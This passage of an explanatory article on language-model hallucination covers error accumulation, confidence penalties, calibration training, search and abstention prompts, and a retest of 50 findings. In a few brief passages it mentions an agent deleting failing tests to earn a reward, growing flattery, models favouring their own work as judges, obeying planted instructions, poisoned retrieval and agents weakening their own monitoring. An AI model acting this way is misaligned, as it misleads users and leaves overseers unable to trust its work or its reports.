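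Karpowicz gives a separate version for transformers in which each part contributes scores for the next token. It compares the losses of the parts with the loss of the combined prediction and finds that the two never match. In his worked example, a tiny model reads "The quick brown" and correctly predicts "fox", but the two still differ by 5.56. Grouping the parts differently changes this number without changing the model's output, so the number can't measure whether an answer is true. Karpowicz says explicitly that his theorems do not prove that any output is false.

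### Small errors in long answers

In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers:

1. Each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. This probability is the same for every token and doesn't depend on what came before.
3. Once an answer has gone wrong, no later token can put it right.
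4. Therefore the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is $(1-e)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. The calculation is valid, but its premises describe real text poorly.

The risk of hallucination in a biography is concentrated in its names, dates and numbers. The 1,000 replies about Richard Feynman, for example, were identical until they named his birthplace. A long reply with one doubtful date may therefore be safer than a short one with three.

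Models can also correct themselves. Suppose a model that is on the right track goes wrong at 1% of steps, and a model that has gone wrong recovers at 10% of steps. Write $e$ and $r$ for these two rates. Over a long text, the share of steps at which the model is on track approaches

$$\frac{r}{e+r}=\frac{0.10}{0.11}\approx 91\%$$

The share levels off above zero. LeCun's conclusion follows if the recovery rate is zero, so his argument depends heavily on the assumption that errors are permanent. They may be permanent in a reply that a user has already read and acted on, but the model can still fix errors in a reasoning trace or a draft program.

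Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models could carry out a simple task. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named new words at every turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. The models didn't have to know any facts or make a plan, so failures came from carrying out the steps. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect at the start.

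The experiment contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, but in a way that partly supports LeCun. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when the history already contained mistakes. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them write reasoning traces removed it in the models tested. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

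The researchers also drew an optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and errors are permanent, a model has an even chance of completing a task with

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Ten times fewer errors allow tasks ten times as long, so what looks like a small gain in accuracy can have a large effect.

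Progress since then is hard to reconcile with a fixed error rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled human. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If a task of that length took 100,000 tokens and errors could not be corrected, a 50% chance of success would require fewer than one fatal error per 140,000 tokens. Either such errors have become extremely rare or the models recover from most of them.

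These are mostly software tasks, and an agent can often run its program and see that it fails. A model writing an obscure person's biography from memory gets no such signal. A 27-hour horizon also means only an even chance of success on tasks of that length. If the risk of failure were constant over time, the same model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Errors do accumulate in long tasks, but the arithmetic doesn't determine how fast.

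### A program that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample, the program mentioned earlier that combines a table of answers with a calculator. It can look up the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, but it replies "I don't know" to anything the table and calculator don't cover, such as a stranger's birthday.

If the table is correct, the program never states a falsehood. It hallucinates under Xu and colleagues' strict definition only because that definition counts abstention as an error. The trade-off between breadth and validity does not affect it because it has no breadth. It looks up each fact in one place, so it never has to reconcile competing answers from different parts. It also copies whole answers, so longer answers are no more likely to contain errors.

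One exception is enough to refute the claim that every language model must hallucinate, and this model is one. Its usefulness is limited, and one might object that it is hardly a language model, because it can't summarise a report or recognise a reworded question. Its table also needs updating, since an entry for the current president will eventually be wrong. Keeping this reliability while answering a useful range of questions is harder, because a flexible model has to judge for itself whether it knows an answer, and it can get that wrong.

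### Some error, confident error and frequent error

"Hallucination is inevitable" can mean that models cannot avoid making some errors, some confident errors, or frequent confident errors. The evidence for these claims is very different.

Some error is unavoidable for any system that must give a definite answer to every question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, so a system that must answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong. Also, no system can reliably state a fact it has no information about. This limit applies to people and ordinary software too.

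A system can avoid confident errors if it is allowed to abstain. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. A model asked whether it is true would be wrong to answer "yes" or "no", but could correctly reply that the axioms don't settle it. Confident errors become unavoidable only under further requirements, such as full breadth without negative examples, or the calibration that gives base models the singleton bound. An open-ended assistant seems very unlikely to reach an error rate of exactly zero in practice, because it would have to recognise every gap in its knowledge.

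None of the four arguments shows that confident errors must be frequent. The singleton bound gives a minimum error rate, but only for calibrated models answering questions about arbitrary facts. The same model's error rate can also change greatly with the prompt. GPT-5-mini, for example, gave far more wrong answers on SimpleQA when told to guess.

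## What training, prompting and tools have fixed

Developers have reduced many of the failures described so far without replacing the transformer. Each remedy works only on failures with a particular cause, and most have drawbacks.

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing pays better than abstaining | Penalties for wrong answers, in tests and in training | Some correct answers |
| The model lacks the fact | Search | Time, and errors from bad or misread sources |
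| A single pass is too short for the work | Reasoning traces and code | More computation |
| The model misreads or drops requirements | Rewards for meeting them, and training to ask questions | Worse replies in other respects, and interruptions |

### Confidence targets

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target $t$ to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and explains the scoring. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

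$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence $p$ is greater than the target $t$. At a target of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. If the model's confidence is 60%, the expected score from answering is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points, so it should answer.

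The September 2025 version of the paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the break-even point from 75% to 67%. A model that was 70% sure would then gain by answering when it should abstain.

A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in the net score on AA-Omniscience, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT and India's entrance exam for engineering colleges.

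Some earlier hallucination tests penalised wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty. If it is hidden, no single model can be best, because a cautious model scores better when the penalty is high and one that guesses more often scores better when it is low. A model given the penalty can adjust. The researchers also want stated penalties in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair faults in software. Another specialised hallucination test would do little while the well-known leaderboards continued to reward guessing.

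A confidence target works only as well as the model estimates its chance of being right. If a model is 80% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

### Rewards for calibration and abstention

Developers can also build the penalty into training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model write a confidence $q$, between 0 and 1, after each answer. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

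$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores −0.81, but with a confidence of 0.2 it scores only −0.04. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p-\left[\,p(1-q)^2+(1-p)\,q^2\,\right]$$

and it is highest when $q=p$. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it writes 0.6, but only 0.20 if it always claims to be certain. The best possible average is $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

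On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, ordinary reinforcement learning left an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy. The new reward reduced the gap to 0.03 and left accuracy about the same. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar kinds of question, but the remaining gaps there were larger. A product could withhold any answer whose stated confidence falls below a threshold, and set a higher threshold for medical questions than for trivia.

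*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a hallucination −1, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model doesn't know a birthday, and some of its attempts give wrong dates while others abstain. Under ordinary scoring they all earn zero, so training doesn't favour abstaining. Under the three-way reward, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. On four sets of factual questions, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

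Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Companies rarely publish the rewards they use, so outsiders can't tell whether similar training explains why GPT-5-mini abstains so much more than o4-mini, or why Gemini 4 Argon has such a low hallucination rate.

The main risk of this training is over-abstention, where the model declines questions it could have answered. A heavy penalty for wrong answers increases this risk. Early in training, a model might be right only 30% of the time. With a penalty of 9, answering would score an average of $0.3-0.7\times9=-6$ points, and the model could learn to decline everything before it learned to answer well.

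### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model can give a wrong answer even when the fact is stored in its weights. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university, that measured storage and recall separately. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts that a model couldn't recall directly. If it recovered 65% of that third, the models would still fail to recall about 12 facts in 100.

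Reasoning traces therefore help with some factual questions as well as with calculation, possibly because a trace can bring up related details that make the right answer more probable. The model shouldn't abstain from these questions, since it can answer them if it gets more tokens. Neither reasoning nor abstaining can produce a fact that training never stored, such as the birthday in the first example, so the model needs a source for it.

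### Search, and what models do with the results

Search puts the missing fact in the context window, but it can also return something false. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a case in which Google's AI treated an April Fools' story as fact. It also notes that sources can contradict each other, and that an attacker can plant false documents for the search system to find, which researchers call poisoned retrieval.

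A model can also misuse a correct source. Vectara's summarising test isolates this problem by giving the model the right text. Xpertscientific (2024) reports hallucination rates of 10.8% for GPT-5.2 at high effort, 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.2% for Grok 4.1 with fast reasoning. The article is dated 2024 but includes figures from late 2025. Vectara counts the summaries that contain anything the text doesn't support, although Xpertscientific treats the rates as shares of the summarised information. A long summary with one invented detail therefore counts the same as one that is mostly invented.

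These rates are far above the 0.7% that Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved on Vectara's older leaderboard, but Vectara had since moved to longer and harder documents. The rates are a year old and don't cover the current leading models. They still show that giving a model the right text doesn't guarantee that its answer will agree with that text.

Models can also make errors when their documents are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 items, 10 of which came with such documents. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered 3 of those 10 questions anyway. In another 10 items, two sources gave contradictory answers, and GPT-4o-mini picked one of them every time. Hintsanen counted all 10 of these responses as hallucinations, although one of the two sources could have been right.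 A user would have received a single confident answer with no sign that the sources disagreed.

References are easier to check. Naser's software took a median of 1.2 seconds to look up each citation in scholarly databases, so checking a paper with 50 references would take about a minute. A simpler filter is to compare the references that several models give. Of the works cited by at least three of Naser's ten models, 95.6% were real. Naser also trained a small classifier to recognise false references from their text alone. On models it had not been trained on, it had an AUROC of 0.83, which is good enough to decide which references to check first, but not which to publish. None of these methods shows whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

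### Reasoning and code

A reasoning trace can take a lot of extra computation relative to the task. DeepSeek-R1's trace for counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" was apparently 377 tokens long, and the answer was a single digit.

In the excerpt of the trace that Kalai and colleagues print, the model also misspelled the word as D-E-E-P-S-E-K, leaving out one of its four Es. This did not affect the count of Ds, but it could easily have led to a wrong count of Es, the kind of mistake that running code avoids.

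Code also helps with random choices, which models make badly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* describes an informal experiment from November 2026 with 320 copies of a Claude model. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, all 40 copies in one group answered 37. The model evidently put almost all of its probability on that number.

Another group of 40 copies were told to pick a number that few of the others would choose. Most looked for something random in their surroundings, found a session identifier and calculated a number from it. But every copy had the same identifier, so 18 of them arrived at 60. Copies that learned the identifier was shared avoided the obvious choice but still clustered at 58 and 86. When each copy had a private token or could run a single command, matching answers were about as rare as with dice. The copies had understood the instruction, but they needed a source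 of randomness that differed from one copy to the next.

Using tools takes more than extra tokens. Code needs a safe place to run, because an agent that can run programs can also do damage with them. The model must also call the tool when it is needed and describe the problem correctly. If the model misreads a question and enters the wrong multiplication into a calculator, the result will be exact but won't answer the question.

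### Training for instructions

Rewarding a model for meeting requirements that a program can check raised its IFBench score but lowered the general quality of its replies. The method depends on having a reliable checker. A program can count words, but it can't determine whether "clean up the failing tests" meant repairing the code or deleting the tests. If a developer rewarded the agent whenever all the tests passed, deleting the failing ones would earn the reward too. For misread instructions, the reward has to depend on whether the person got what they wanted.

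*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a reply affects the rest of the conversation by simulating it. A simulated user responds to each candidate reply, the conversation continues for a few turns, and the reply's reward depends on how well things turn out. This method can reward a clarifying question for the better answer it leads to, which a grader judging each reply on its own could not do. In a study with 201 people, models trained this way raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

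Training takes more compute when it simulates several continuations for every reply. The result also depends on how realistic the simulated user is. If that user always knows the answer and never minds another question, the model may learn to ask too many questions. Real users sometimes don't know the answer, like the shop owner who asked for a retry module.

### Telling a model to abstain

A prompt is the easiest remedy to apply because it requires no training. Hintsanen tested how well a plain instruction to abstain works, using 50 items. Ten could be answered from the document in the prompt. For the other 40, the correct response was to abstain, because the document was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or because the prompt pressed the model to answer a question it had no information about.

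Each model answered under four conditions: an ordinary prompt, an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, an automatic gate that blocked doubtful answers, and both the instruction and the gate. The table gives the share of all 50 items on which each model hallucinated.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
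| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction reduced hallucinations to zero on 40 items in the two stronger models, but each model then declined one of the ten answerable items. With so few items, the true rate of declining answerable items could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, and the true hallucination rate could still be several percent.

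The value of the instruction depends on what share of questions are answerable. In this test, GPT-4o-mini avoided 19 hallucinations and lost one correct answer. But if a product received 1,000 questions and 900 were answerable, the instruction would, at the same rates, prevent about 48 hallucinations and lose 90 correct answers. It would then be worth using only if a wrong answer did at least about twice as much harm as a correct one did good.

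The gate works without the model's cooperation. It generates three answers to the question and one to a reworded version, so it requires at least four answers instead of one. It then scores three things from 0 to 1: how far the answers agree ($A$), how stable they are when the question is reworded ($P$), and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text ($C$). It blocks the answer if

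$$1-\frac{A+P+C}{3}>0.55$$

The gate failed on items with contradictory sources. The two stronger models still hallucinated 70% of the time on these items, because they chose one source and kept to it. The lowest scores among these answers were 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for stability and 0.26 for overlap with the text. Even an answer with all three of these values would score $1-1.39/3\approx0.54$ and pass. Like semantic entropy, the gate misses errors that a model makes consistently. The instruction caught these errors, at least in the two stronger models.

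In a second test, Hintsanen gave the same models 100 general-knowledge questions without any document and counted every answer as a hallucination. With an ordinary prompt, all three models answered every question. With the instruction to rely on documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions. Many of the answers may have been true, so the test measures whether models obey the instruction rather than how often they are wrong.

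The gate blocked 98% to 100% of the answers in this test, partly because $C$ in its formula is always zero without a document. An answer therefore passes only if agreement and stability add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. A gate like this would also block many correct answers from memory.

### Where prompts fail

Hintsanen's results for GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that an instruction to abstain works least well on weaker models, which tend to have the most gaps in their knowledge. Developers can train small models to decline well, but a prompt alone may not be enough.

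A prompt can also make hallucination more likely without the user intending it. Naser asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and all ten models invented a larger share of the recent ones. The difference ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Recent papers have had less time to appear in other texts, so a model has had fewer chances to learn them. Naser gives overall rates of 74.1% for recent references and 55.0% for seminal ones. Both are well above the 41.7% for the whole audit, so they can't cover all of its citations, but the difference was in the same direction for every model.

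In a study from the fact-checking platform Lenz, leading models judged whether claims were true and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Lenz Research reports that 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10, yet at least one model disagreed with the others on 63% of the claims. Some of these disagreements were less serious because they involved verdicts between true and false, and the study measured agreement rather than correctness. Still, models that contradict each other can't all be right, and ratings that are nearly always high don't help a user decide which model to trust. The training described by Damani and colleagues is meant to fix this problem.

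A model can also drop an instruction to abstain late in a long conversation, as it can any other rule.

### Fifty findings, tested again

The broadest evidence on how much has improved comes from Queen and Zou, who repeated 50 widely cited studies of language models with the original set-ups. They tested 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They scaled each finding so that 1 was the effect in the original paper and 0 was no effect. They then fitted a trend to the results by release date and took its value on September 30, 2026.

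A finding has "expired" if the fitted effect is at most a fifth of the original. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had strengthened. The table lists the findings most relevant to hallucination, instructions and architecture.

| Verdict | Examples |
|---|---|
| Expired | Invented references; miscounted letters; errors in arithmetic in bases other than ten; missed facts in the middle of a long text; giving up correct answers when challenged |
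| Weakened | Hallucinations in specialised fields; invented names of software packages; trouble with instructions spread over several messages; obeying instructions planted in outside text; the reversal curse; two-hop questions |
| Persisted | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Stronger | Uneven "random" numbers; praise that follows the user's preference; models favouring their own work when they act as judges |

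Several of the failures that people most often cite against language models are among the findings that no longer hold. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that the effects behind those findings lasted about 16 months on average. A tendency to reason for too long about simple arithmetic disappeared only a month and a half after researchers described it.

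In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, and 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were fabricated. Under the definition, the finding would count as expired if the rate fell to 11%, a fifth of what it was. The best current models do much better than that. Queen and Zou found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references in response to the same prompts. Some other models still did, so an author who uses one of them doesn't benefit from the improvement.

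How far each failure has been fixed broadly depends on its cause. Models can handle tasks involving letters and unusual number bases by using a reasoning trace or a program, so the earlier findings no longer hold. The reversal curse and failures on two-hop questions, which Queen and Zou group among "structural limits", have lessened but not disappeared. The same is true of hallucinations in specialised fields, as one would expect if they come from facts that appear rarely in training data. Invented package names are a practical danger because an attacker can register one and wait for programmers to install the attacker's code.

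The two findings about flattery went in opposite directions. Newer models are less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, but their praise depends more on what the user seems to like. One speculative explanation is that training can check whether an answer is correct but has no such check for praise, and people may reward the flattering version. This would also fit the fact that most of the persistent findings concern preferences and judgement.

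### What a fitted trend cannot show

A trend across a group of models may not hold for the one someone is using. Suppose half of the newest models invented 2% of their references and the other half invented 20%. The average would be 11%, so the earlier finding would be out of date, even though half of the models would still invent 20% of their references.

The trend also doesn't show why an effect declined, because the newer models differ from the older ones in size, data, post-training and use of reasoning traces. Some failures may have declined partly because they became well known. Web pages now discuss how many Rs are in "strawberry", so a model can learn that answer as a fact without getting better at counting letters in other words. Testing models on new examples of the same problem would help to distinguish memorized answers from real improvement.

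A failure that persists in newer models isn't necessarily due to their architecture. Nearly all current models use transformers, but nearly all of them also learn by predicting the next token in similar text, so a limit they share could come from the architecture or the training. The reversal curse, for example, seems to depend more on the direction of the training text than on attention.

The selection of findings matters too, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited studies, and striking results attract more citations. Some of the original effects may have been unusually large by chance, and those would look smaller on any later test. The 50 findings also come from papers published up to late 2025, so they can't include failures discovered since, such as agents weakening their own monitoring, and the number of new failures could be growing even as fewer of the old ones persist.

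A failure can also change form. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested models from five providers for bias in choosing which start-ups to invest in. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests. When a provider replaced a model, the bias persisted in the successor, but its size and form changed significantly. Even a model with an unchanged name had a different pattern of bias a year later. Facchini studied bias rather than hallucination, but the same could happen with invented references. A model might stop inventing papers and instead cite real ones for claims they don't support, and a test that only looked for nonexistent papers would record this as an improvement.
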